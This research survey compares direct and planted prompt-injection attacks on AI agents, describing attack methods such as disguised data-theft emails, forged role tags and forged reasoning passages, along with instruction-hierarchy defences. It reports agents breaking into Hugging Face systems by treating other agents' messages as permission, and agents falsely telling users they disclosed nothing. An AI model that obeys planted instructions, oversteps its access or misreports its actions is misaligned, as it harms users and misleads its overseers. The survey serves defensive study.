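| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 20.0 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

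Five of the seven agents were more vulnerable to data theft than to prohibited content under both direct and indirect attacks. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in these two categories. The prohibited-content figures are rough because they seem to be based on only ten tasks per attack type.

None of the agents stole data when Chen and colleagues stated that goal openly. So the agents can recognise data theft as wrong when someone calls it that, and the optimised attacks work by disguising it. In one attack, a user asks an agent running GPT-5.4 to check his recent email and deal with any action items. One long email about security compliance ends by requesting, supposedly as evidence for an audit, a database access token that someone has posted in a Slack channel. The agent finds the token and emails it to the attacker. Searching Slack and sending an email are ordinary steps, and one of the few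 clues is that the "compliance" address is a Gmail account outside the company.

Chen and colleagues distinguish harmful content from harmful actions, but their results don't fit this distinction perfectly. Direct attacks meant to make agents present invented records or approvals as real succeeded in 30% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent. An invented approval is also harmful text, but nobody can tell that it's false without checking the records. Whether the harm is visible in the request may matter more than whether the result is text or an action.

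If so, agents should rarely refuse when their user's request is innocent and the harm lies elsewhere. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied this situation in computer-operating agents. Those running inside an agent framework proceeded without refusing in about 95% of tasks or more, whichever model they used. This measure is generous because it counts a task if the agent proceeded in any of three runs. Claude models that operated the computer without such a framework refused considerably more often.

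The newest models are much better at recognising harm that emerges from context. In *SEAM*, where the danger becomes clear only when information from different screens is combined, Claude Opus 5.5 at low reasoning effort never took the harmful action, and it stopped and named the risk in 90.3% of runs. It also stopped and named a risk in 16.0% of runs on harmless versions of the tasks, where stopping was unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs, but another 26.0% never finished, so its caution is harder to judge. Nobody in these tasks tries to hide the danger, so the results may not apply to an attacker who disguises a theft as an audit.

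### When the same request arrives in a tool result

A model might also refuse a harmful request less often simply because the request arrives in a tool result. To test this, a researcher could put the same request in a user's message and in an email that the agent reads, check that the model treats it as an instruction both times, and compare how often it refuses. No one seems to have published this comparison.

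Syed and Yasaei's experiment used identical text for direct and planted requests, but their success rates don't show whether a model that made no harmful tool call refused the request or ignored it. Rodríguez and colleagues and Pan and colleagues measured refusal, but the user made the request in every condition. Their results show that models refuse less often when they have tools, which should make both routes easier for an attacker, but don't show that planted requests have an additional advantage.

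*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* trained classifiers to estimate which speaker a model attributes a passage to. When a tool result contained text written in a user's style, the classifiers gave a 76% to 88% probability that it was the user's. If refusal depends on the apparent speaker, a planted request that sounds like the user should trigger refusal about as often as a real request from the user. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that the internal activity of two small models also contains information about whether a command is an instruction or just data, beyond what its surface form shows. A model that used this information might ignore the planted command without needing to refuse it.

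The apparent source of a text can affect refusal. In another experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the researchers added forged passages of reasoning to users' harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the passages registered least strongly as the model's own reasoning and 90% when they registered most strongly. But neither study tested whether refusal differs when a harmful request seems to come from a tool rather than the user.

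Zhang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark puts the same kinds of instruction in the user's prompt (a direct attack) and in a tool's response (an indirect attack), and it records refusals separately for each. Averaged over 13 models, agents refused 6.53% of direct attacks and 8.61% of indirect ones. Eight of the models refused direct attacks more often, but some of the other five refused indirect attacks much more often, which raised the indirect average.

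Those averages understate how often the agents refused planted instructions that they had recognised as instructions, because they include attacks in which the agent ignored the tool's text and so neither refused nor complied. Among attacks that ended in either a refusal or a success, refusals made up about 8% on the direct route and 24% on the indirect one. These shares are approximate because they leave out attacks that the agent tried but failed to carry out. They don't support the idea that agents are generally less likely to refuse harmful instructions when they come from a tool.

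The direct attacks in this benchmark are atypical because the user is innocent. Models may find the same instruction more suspicious in the middle of a tool's response. Zhang and colleagues also had each agent's own model judge whether the agent had refused, and the weaker models may have been poor judges.

### What stronger refusal should do to the gap

Every direct attack fails if the model refuses the request, whereas many indirect attacks fail before the model would have to refuse anything. Stronger refusal should therefore lower the direct success rate by more percentage points than the indirect one.

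Suppose an agent sees and accepts 40% of planted instructions as instructions, and completes 90% of the actions it attempts. If it refuses 20% of its user's harmful requests and 10% of the planted instructions it has accepted, direct attacks succeed 72% of the time and indirect attacks about 32%. The gap, direct minus indirect, is about 40 points. If the developer then strengthens the agent's training so that it refuses 80% of the user's harmful requests and 40% of the planted instructions it has accepted, direct attacks succeed 18% of the time and indirect attacks about 22%, so the gap falls to about −4 points.

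Two models in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues seem to fit this prediction. GPT-4o refused direct attacks far more often than any other model and had the only negative gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused very few direct attacks and had a large positive gap. The refusal rates below are percentages of all attacks.

| Model | Refused, direct | Refused, indirect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.05 | 6.50 | −2.1 |
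| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.00 | 16.85 | +43.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.65 | 25.50 | +31.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.85 | 0.25 | +50.9 |
| Average of 13 models | 6.53 | 8.61 | +45.1 |

However, refusal is too rare to explain most of these differences. If every attack that GPT-4o refused had succeeded, its direct rate would have been 80.4% and its indirect rate 69.0%, for a gap of +11 points. Refusal could therefore have changed the sign of GPT-4o's gap, but it accounts for at most about 14 of the 47 points between that gap and the average. GPT-4o-mini refused almost no direct or indirect attacks, and its gap was 53 points higher than GPT-4o's.

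The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet count against the claim that refusal gives less protection from indirect attacks than from direct ones. The model refused indirect attacks more than three times as often as direct ones, and without those refusals, as many as 85% of indirect attacks could have succeeded. Refusal probably widened the gap between direct and indirect attack success for this model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

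Across all 13 models, those that refused more direct attacks tended to have smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.79. But each extra percentage point of refusal went with a gap about four points smaller, and the refusals themselves can lower the direct success rate by at most one point, so something else must vary along with refusal. Incompetence is part of it, since Mixtral-8x7B and the smaller Llama 3 refused fairly often but failed at most direct attacks without refusing them.

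GPT-3.5 Turbo's direct attack success rate of 98.40% and refusal rate of 3.00% add up to more than 100%, so the benchmark must have counted some attacks as both successful and refused. Either the agent refused after using the attacker's tool or the judge made mistakes.

Pan and colleagues more recently tested models on harmful user requests from AgentHarm and planted instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent. Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini refused similar shares of the harmful requests, 40.3% and 38.6%, but basic injections succeeded 56.4% of the time against Gemini and never against GPT-5.4-mini. A model's refusal rate for user requests is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle planted instructions.

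The same team then added a safeguard in which, before the agent acts, the model uses plain-text tool descriptions to judge whether a request is safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, and injection success fell from 25.6% to 2.5%. If every request that the agents didn't refuse counts as a successful direct attack, the gap shrank from about +51 points to +27, as predicted. However, the safeguard cut successful injections by 90% and unrefused requests by only 61%.

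In DTap's customer-relations results, the prediction holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fails for Opus 4.6, a stronger model. Against Sonnet, direct attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time and attacks through planted text 40.6%. Opus was harder to attack by either route, but its gap was positive, with direct attacks succeeding 11.1% of the time and indirect ones 3.9%. Its direct rate was only 5.6 points lower than Sonnet's, while its indirect rate was 36.7 points lower. Better refusal of harmful requests may explain some of that difference, but a model can also resist planted text by noticing that its user never asked for the action.

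## Telling the user's instructions from text in the data

Before an agent can refuse a planted request in an email, it has to take the request as an instruction and not just as part of the email's content. Far more planted instructions probably fail at this step than are refused. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a Unix terminal and 40 long tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and planted instructions in files, filenames and program output. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, and no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. About 80% of runs ended with neither a success nor an open refusal, so open refusal can explain hardly any of the failures. In some of those runs, the agent may not have reached the text, or may have tried to obey it and failed.

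Role tags in the token stream mark each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. The tags are also tokens, and they affect how the model treats the text only because of its training.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

The usual approach comes from Wallace, Xiao and colleagues' *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that models, including OpenAI's, were easy to attack because they often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users and strangers. They proposed ranking the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above the output of tools.

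A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a customer's request that a car-sales chatbot speak Spanish. If the customer tells the chatbot to sell him a car for $1, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. Wallace and colleagues also count an instruction as misaligned if it is merely unrelated to the higher-ranked ones.

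"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training examples for both compatible and misaligned instructions. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, put the parts at different ranks in the hierarchy, and trained the model to write the whole poem. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

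For web browsing, the researchers treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned. They planted instructions in the results, written by a second model that was rewarded whenever it confused the model being trained. They then trained that model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. Ignoring the text is more useful than refusing, because the user, who didn't plant it, still gets an answer.

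Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and improved its resistance to attacks by up to 63%. It also became more resistant to text planted in the output of non-browser tools, which the training examples had not covered, but it sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Explaining the ranking in the system prompt, without any training, worked much less well.

Newer instruction hierarchies have more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, listed here from highest to lowest priority: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, the settings for each user, the user's message, and data and tool outputs. The model has to learn which level takes priority in each of the ten possible pairs.

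Models can also learn shortcuts, most obviously refusing whenever two instructions seem to disagree. *HIPO* (2026), which trains models to put the system prompt above the user, therefore mixes conflicting and compatible instructions in equal numbers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) also point out in *IH-Challenge* that a model may break the ranking simply because it is bad at following the higher-ranked instruction.

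Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, while an automated attacker generated new conflicts between instructions. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and it got the maximum score on an internal test of planted instructions. That test used fixed attacks, which often make a defence look stronger than it is.

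The kinds of conflict in the training set matter as well as their number. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. They found that two existing training sets, from OpenAI and NVIDIA, contained no examples of one goal conflicting with another. Planted instructions often create this kind of conflict, since the attacker wants the agent to do a different job.

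Their own examples are deliberately artificial. In one, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of text tags, and the user's message tells the model to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct response is the user's message, unchanged, between the two tags. The model has to process an instruction as text without carrying it out, as an agent should when an email it is summarising contains a malicious instruction. A short program computes the correct and incorrect responses for each of 9,544 such pairs of system prompt and user message, and training makes the model more likely to produce the correct one.

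To measure the result without penalising a model for being bad at the underlying task, they compared its performance with and without a conflict:

**Conflict resistance = performance with the conflicting instruction ÷ performance without it**

Training raised the average by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, on tasks very different from the training examples. In one task, a user asks for an analysis of a code repository whose documentation includes an instruction to run an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run the command, while the trained version summarised the repository and asked before installing anything. Some scores exceeded 100%, meaning the model did its job better when somebody was trying to distract it, which suggests it had become overly defensive. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the trained models.

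They also describe a case in which some agents got the ranking wrong. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that might help with their tasks. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system prompts.

### Why obeying the user more reliably can widen the gap

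An instruction hierarchy puts the user above the tools, so it protects an innocent user against a stranger but gives no protection against the user himself. In the stage-by-stage formula, training of this kind lowers P(taken as an instruction) for planted text, a factor that appears only in the indirect success rate. If nothing else changes, the gap grows by exactly as much as the indirect rate falls:

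**Increase in gap = P(seen) × P(not refused) × P(completed) × fall in P(taken as an instruction)**

Suppose an agent complies with 40% of its user's harmful requests and completes 90% of the actions it attempts. It reads 90% of planted instructions, treats half of those as instructions from its user, and refuses a fifth of that half. Direct attacks then succeed 36% of the time and indirect attacks about 32%, a gap of roughly +4 points. If training cuts the share it treats as its user's instructions from 50% to 10%, the indirect rate drops to 6.5%, but a malicious user can still do as much harm as before. The gap therefore grows to almost +30 points even though the agent has become safer.

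Training could even make the agent more dangerous when its user is malicious, if it learned to give user requests more weight. Chen and colleagues explain the positive gaps in DTap similarly, suggesting that most of the agents trust user prompts more and prioritise following them. They did not test this by changing how much an agent trusts its user.

However, the hierarchy also puts the developer above the user. If a system prompt forbids sending customer data outside the company, training on conflicts between developers and users should help the agent refuse the salesman's request. The benefit may extend beyond explicit rules. Wallace and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training data, but resistance to them still rose by more than 30%. Guo and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. If the example agent's compliance with harmful requests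 also fell from 40% to 20%, the gap would be about +11.5 points instead of +30.

The effect of hierarchy training on the gap thus depends on which conflicts the training covers and on whether the system prompt contains a rule against the direct attack. Running the same direct and indirect attacks on one agent before and after hierarchy training would settle the question, but no one seems to have published such an experiment. In OpenClaw, the indirect attack success rate fell by half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while the direct rate fell by only a quarter. This matches the argument's prediction, but OpenAI changed many other things between those models.

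### Some channels get more trust than others

An agent has to follow skills and rely on tool descriptions, so it would be useless if it gave all tool-related material the lowest priority. DTap's results show how much the resulting trust varies by channel. The table compares the Gemini 3 Pro figures given earlier with those for two other agents. Each figure is the percentage of attacks through one channel alone that succeeded, with malicious and innocent users pooled.

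| Agent | User's prompt | Tool description | Skill | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 49.3 | 41.7 | 83.3 | 22.2 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 63.4 | 83.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 19.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar attack success rates in three of the four columns. In the fourth, tool descriptions, attacks succeeded 21.7 points more often on Gemini. Attacks planted in data, such as emails and web pages, succeeded only slightly more often on Gemini than on GPT-5.4, and much less often than malicious prompts did on Gemini. So the difference between the two agents' indirect rates seems to come mostly from tool descriptions.

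Gemini's negative gap therefore depends on how many tool attacks a benchmark contains. Suppose a benchmark used only tool descriptions and planted data, and that the pooled rates also held when the user was innocent. If tool attacks made up a share w of the total, Gemini's indirect rate would be:

**Indirect ASR = 63.4w + 26.7(1 − w)**

This exceeds Gemini's overall direct rate of 47.9% only if w is above about 58%. With an equal mix of tool attacks and planted data, Gemini would have a small positive gap. GPT-5.4's gap would be positive with any mix.

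Chen and colleagues explain Gemini's negative gap differently. They suggest in one place that Gemini follows instructions less strongly but resists openly malicious prompts better, and in another that it has strong prompt-level safeguards. Neither explanation fits their results well. Gemini completed more ordinary tasks than any other agent, and its success rate for direct attacks is the fourth-highest of the eight. Its rate for indirect attacks is the unusual one, because it is the highest of all.

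They also credit OpenClaw with being good at judging external plugins, because tool attacks on it succeeded only 21.1% of the time with GPT-5.5. But the rate evidently depends heavily on the model, since it was 42.9% with GPT-5.2 and 63.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, slightly higher than Gemini's.

The skill figures are the least certain. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 18 tasks. If that is the total, 83.3% means 15 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 94%, which is still well above the rate for planted data. Claude's 27.8% would be 5 successes, and 18 tasks are too few to show whether attacks through skills work better or worse on Claude than attacks through tools.

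An attacker who controls two channels can use one to support the other, for example by using a tool description to tell the agent to act on requests in a certain email. Against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework, attacks through tool descriptions alone succeeded 50.1% of the time, and adding planted data raised the rate to 65.6%. The combination helped against all four agents running GPT-5 models but made almost no difference against Claude and Gemini. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, it was much less successful than tool descriptions alone. The attacks were developed on GPT-5.1, so combining channels may be more effective only against that family of models.

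### When wording and format outweigh the label

A model can rank sources correctly and still follow a third party's instructions if it mistakes them for the user's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* measures this mistake with classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The researchers trained the classifiers on passages of ordinary web text, placing each passage inside five different role tags. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifiers could learn only how the tags affected the model's internal activity. Even so, they mostly attributed user-style text in a tool result to the user.

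How strongly a model mistakes an injected command for the user's also predicts whether an attack will work. The researchers embedded one fixed command in web pages, using 212 framings, and made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's and 70% when it registered most strongly. Claiming that the text came from the user could be enough to shift how the model represented it. Framings that made this claim were 24% of the total, but they made up the entire top 5% when framings were ranked by how strongly the command registered as the user's.

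A framing might also make a command more persuasive for another reason, so this experiment doesn't prove that role confusion caused the successes. The forged reasoning passages described earlier give better causal evidence. Harmful chat requests with these passages succeeded 61% of the time. Rewriting the passages to keep the argument but remove the imitation cut that to 10%. The forged reasoning also raised the success rate of planted commands from 2% or less on most models to between 56% and 70%. An agent can therefore pass a standard injection test and still fail very often when the planted text is written in a different style. The internal measurements cover only four open-weight models, so they may not apply to the largest models.

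The same study also found that the later text appears, the less strongly it registers as a system prompt, and that inserting a system tag makes no difference. Tool descriptions often come near the start, sometimes inside the system prompt, which may be one reason models are more likely to follow instructions in them than in emails. The study did not test tool descriptions.

Attackers can also imitate the tags that a model's developer uses to separate roles. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) formatted planted text to resemble these tags, so that part of a tool's output appeared to be a new message from a role with more authority. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against six open-weight models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

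| Model | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged roles | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 8.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 50.1 | 79.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 15.7 | 67.4 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 17.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.5 look almost immune to plain-text attacks on both benchmarks, but attacks with forged roles succeeded against each model more than half the time on one of the two. For GPT-OSS-120B on AgentDojo, switching from plain text to forged roles would change the gap between direct and indirect attack success by 51 points, even if the direct rate stayed the same.

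Chang and colleagues suggest that forged roles work best on models whose role markers are short and explicit. Grok-2's format has only weak markers, and on InjecAgent forged roles raised the success rate of attacks on it by 1.2 points. But on AgentDojo the increase was 13.2 points, close to Llama 4's 16.2, so the explanation is at best partial. The attack also worked on commercial models whose formats are secret, and attacks written in another model's format worked better when that format was closer to the target's. Filtering out the exact markers is not enough, because imperfect imitations also worked.

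Labels can still help when attackers don't forge them. Nguyen and colleagues wrapped everything an agent read in markers that stated its source, such as the contents of a file. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them, this reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 25.7%. An explicit warning against injected instructions reduced it to 14.3%, much lower than early experience with GPT-3.5 Turbo would suggest. Both measures had side effects. With the labels, the share of users' tasks completed fell by 18.3 points for Gemma 3 12B but only 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. The attacks were not adapted to either defence, and an attacker who knew the labels could try to imitate them.

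### Instructions that fit the user's task

A planted instruction may look like part of the job even when it doesn't imitate the user. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated instructions in files and program output as steps it had to take before it could do what the user wanted. Attacks on it succeeded in 26.3% of runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. A model like this can follow a planted instruction without mistaking it for the user's, as long as it treats the instruction as a necessary step in the user's task.

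Wang and colleagues tested how much this fit matters in StakeBench's online shop. In one version, the planted text promoted a product in the same category as the one the shopper wanted. In another, it promoted a product from a different category, and in a third it asked for something other than a purchase. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded and the share in which it seriously disrupted the shopper's task.

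| Planted goal | BrowserUse, success | BrowserUse, disruption | NanoBrowser, success | NanoBrowser, disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a similar product | 70.83 | 12.50 | 79.17 | 8.33 |
| Buy a dissimilar product | 30.56 | 9.72 | 27.78 | 12.50 |
| Do something else | 5.56 | 27.78 | 27.78 | 48.61 |

BrowserUse followed planted requests much less often the further they were from what the shopper intended. If about 73% of runs reached the planted text, as in the earlier exposure test on the same agent, BrowserUse carried out about 97% of the requests it read for similar purchases, 42% of those for dissimilar purchases and 8% of the unrelated requests. The last estimate is the least reliable, because the agent behaved erratically in more than a quarter of those runs and may have reached the text less often.

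NanoBrowser also bought similar products far more often than dissimilar ones, but it carried out unrelated requests as often as it bought dissimilar products. It seriously disrupted the shopper's task in almost half of the runs with unrelated requests, so text can ruin the user's task even when it fails to achieve the attacker's goal.

How well a planted instruction fits the user's task affects the gap between direct and indirect attack success, because an indirect attacker has to write the instruction before knowing what the user will ask for. A benchmark that pairs each planted instruction with a well-matched task will report a higher indirect success rate than one that pairs them at random. Matched pairing is reasonable if attackers can predict the task, as a seller can when he knows that anyone reading his product page is thinking of buying something.

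Agents could also catch planted text by checking it against the material around it. Wang and colleagues took a hostile review meant to make an agent cancel an order and changed only the rating next to it. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 55.56% of runs when the rating matched the review's negative tone, but in only 19.44% when the rating contradicted the review. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86.11% of runs with either rating. The percentages are consistent with just 36 runs per condition, but the drop from 20 successes to 7 against GPT-5 is unlikely to be chance.

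The contradiction between the review and its rating apparently had some effect on GPT-5, but the test detected none on Gemini. Sensitivity to such contradictions offers little protection in a real shop, because the reviewer also chooses the rating and can easily make it match the text.

Misleading content contains no instruction, so this stage doesn't catch it. In a small experiment with three pack sizes of Diet Pepsi, the same team added false promotional cues to the picture of the least popular one and changed nothing else. Agents then chose that pack 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. Adding a low rating next to the picture reduced this to 23.33%.

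### Training on successful attacks

Developers also run an automated attacker against an agent and retrain the agent on every injection that succeeds. This can teach it to recognise those attacks but not their source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* argues that current defences mostly work this way, which would explain why models do well on familiar injections and fail on new ones. Meta-SecAlign fits this pattern, since fixed attacks on AgentDojo rarely beat it and adaptive ones nearly always did.

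In November 2026, Zorz reported in Help Net Security (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*) that agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack. The research was by He, Wang and colleagues (2026, *PIPETTE*), who ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and then trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks.

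| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate while collecting attacks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Success of the strongest new attack after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The comparison is between two trained agents, so it does not show that training made either of them worse than the original model. The final rates are also based on only 40 tasks, which the researchers picked because simple attacks already worked on them. One agent was hijacked on 19 tasks and the other on 11, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, which makes a fluke less likely.

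He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition in the larger collection. Both programs use reinforcement learning. They write a group of attacks on the same task, give each a reward r of 1 if it hijacks the agent and 0 if it doesn't, and compare it with the rest of the group:

**Advantage = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards**

If two attacks in a group of eight succeed, each gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes attacks like the two successes more likely. The calculation doesn't reward new ideas, so a program that has found one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, is likely to keep using it.

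Both programs have additions meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. Zorz notes that RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick very well but remain vulnerable to others.

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built in response, breaks successful attacks down into recurring strategies and gives the attack program an extra reward for successes that the known strategies don't explain. It also changes how the agent learns from the attacks. Standard methods give one score to a whole run, which doesn't show where the agent went wrong, and the agent may learn to abandon the task whenever something looks suspicious. PIPETTE adds feedback on individual tokens, discouraging those that serve the planted instruction and encouraging those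 that serve the user's task.

Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after this training, up from 61.86%. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries still hijacked up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model.

The user is innocent in all of these examples, so they teach the agent to keep working for the user and ignore instructions from anyone else. They don't train it to refuse a user who wants to steal the customer list. Such training should lower the success rate of indirect attacks and leave that of direct attacks largely unchanged, and the gap should widen as the training gets more effective.

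## What the agent framework changes

Training changes how a model interprets and evaluates text, while the agent framework controls which text the model receives and what happens to its replies. A developer can change the framework without retraining the model. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how browser agents leak private facts, reproduces the input that the BrowserUse framework sends its model. The input starts with a long system prompt, followed by the user's request, the agent's notes on its earlier steps, its plan, a list of the clickable elements on the page and a screenshot. The model replies with its reasoning, a note to remember, its next goal and one or more browser actions.

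Nearly all of this is a design choice. Another framework might run one tool call at a time, label tool results differently, or use separate modules for planning and clicking. It might also ask the user to approve risky actions, such as emailing the customer list outside the company. In an indirect attack, the user is an employee who only wanted his mail summarised, so he will probably refuse. In a direct attack, the user is the salesman who ordered the theft, so he will approve. An approval step therefore lowers the indirect success rate, but it can lower the direct rate only if someone other than the user gives the approval.

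An approval request should also show the tool call itself, because an agent's account of its own actions is unreliable. In 34.5% of the sessions where Shahriar and colleagues' agents leaked a private fact, the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing.

### GPT-5.2 in two frameworks

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in both OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenClaw, using the same DTap tasks and attacks. Both direct and indirect attacks succeeded less often in OpenClaw, and the gap between their success rates was smaller. GPT-5.2 completed almost as many ordinary tasks in OpenClaw (78.5%) as in the Agents SDK (80.5%). The table gives attack success rates (%) and gaps (percentage points), overall and for eight of the 14 domains.

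| Domain | Direct, Agents SDK | Direct, OpenClaw | Indirect, Agents SDK | Indirect, OpenClaw | Gap, Agents SDK | Gap, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **58.8** | **38.6** | **46.7** | **35.6** | **+12.1** | **+3.0** |
| Workflow | 69.1 | 30.9 | 63.1 | 26.1 | +6.0 | +4.8 |
| File system | 83.6 | 33.7 | 44.3 | 20.0 | +39.3 | +13.7 |
| Finance | 51.5 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 26.2 | +11.1 | −0.2 |
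| Telecom | 60.7 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 42.3 | +17.4 | −0.5 |
| Medical | 71.1 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 48.2 | +23.9 | −5.1 |
| Code | 62.5 | 32.9 | 79.3 | 65.3 | −16.8 | −32.4 |
| Legal | 59.5 | 51.5 | 66.2 | 65.0 | −6.7 | −13.5 |
| Research | 63.2 | 58.7 | 7.0 | 5.8 | +56.2 | +52.9 |

OpenClaw reduced the success rate of direct attacks by about a third and that of indirect attacks by about a quarter. In telecom and medicine, it made GPT-5.2 much harder to misuse but gave no measurable protection against planted text. These results fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that OpenClaw is good at judging outside material. If that were its main strength, the indirect rate should have fallen more than the direct one.

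The comparison uses the same model in both frameworks, but the frameworks differ in many ways. Chen and colleagues recommend sandboxing tool calls, reasoning about consequences before acting and isolating trusted input, but they didn't test any of these separately. They also developed the attacks on an agent in OpenAI's framework, which could explain some of OpenClaw's advantage.

Success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly on average, but in workflow GPT-5.2's rate fell from 76.4% to 61.0%. If direct attacks had become harder to complete in the same proportion, their success rate would have dropped from 69.1% to about 55%. It dropped to 30.9%, so the agent's reduced ability to complete tasks probably explains less than half of the fall in attack success.

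OpenClaw is not safer for every model. In workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 completed more ordinary tasks in OpenClaw than in Claude Code (91.5% against 82.7%), but attacks also succeeded slightly more often. Direct attacks succeeded 22.1% of the time in OpenClaw and 19.2% in Claude Code, while indirect attacks succeeded 18.3% and 11.1% of the time. With about 100 tasks per route, these differences in attack success could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also list OpenClaw running GPT-5.1, the model they used to develop the attacks, among the most vulnerable agents in workflow.

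### Does the framework matter more than the model?

Chen and colleagues say that the framework plays the dominant role in robustness for most of their agents, but their results suggest that this depends on whether the attack is direct or uses planted text. Moving GPT-5.2 to OpenClaw lowered the success rate of direct attacks about twice as much as then replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5. The change of model lowered the success rate of indirect attacks more than the change of framework did. This comparison covers only three agents.

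*Trojan Horse* (2026) also found that the model mattered more than the framework for text planted in code repositories. Changing the model within a fixed framework moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 points. *HarnessSafe* (2026) found that both the model and the framework had large effects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, while different models in Claude Code scored between 22.7 and 58.7. These are overall scores on the benchmark's own scale, not attack success rates.

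Comparisons of how much the model and the framework affect attack success tend to make whichever one the researchers varied more look more important. If a study tests many models but only two frameworks, attack success will usually vary more across the models, even if changing the model typically matters no more than changing the framework.

### Acting first and refusing afterwards

Chen and colleagues conjecture that batching causes the late refusals they saw in agents built on OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. A model can put several tool calls in one reply, and a framework that favours batches runs them all before the model sees any results, so the model can reconsider only after the payment has gone through. They say Claude Code and OpenClaw run calls one after another, which lets the model stop partway.

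Late refusals should raise the direct rate more than the indirect one, because models have more direct requests to refuse. If a share b of refusals comes too late, the effective refusal rate falls:

**Effective refusal rate = refusal rate × (1 − b)**

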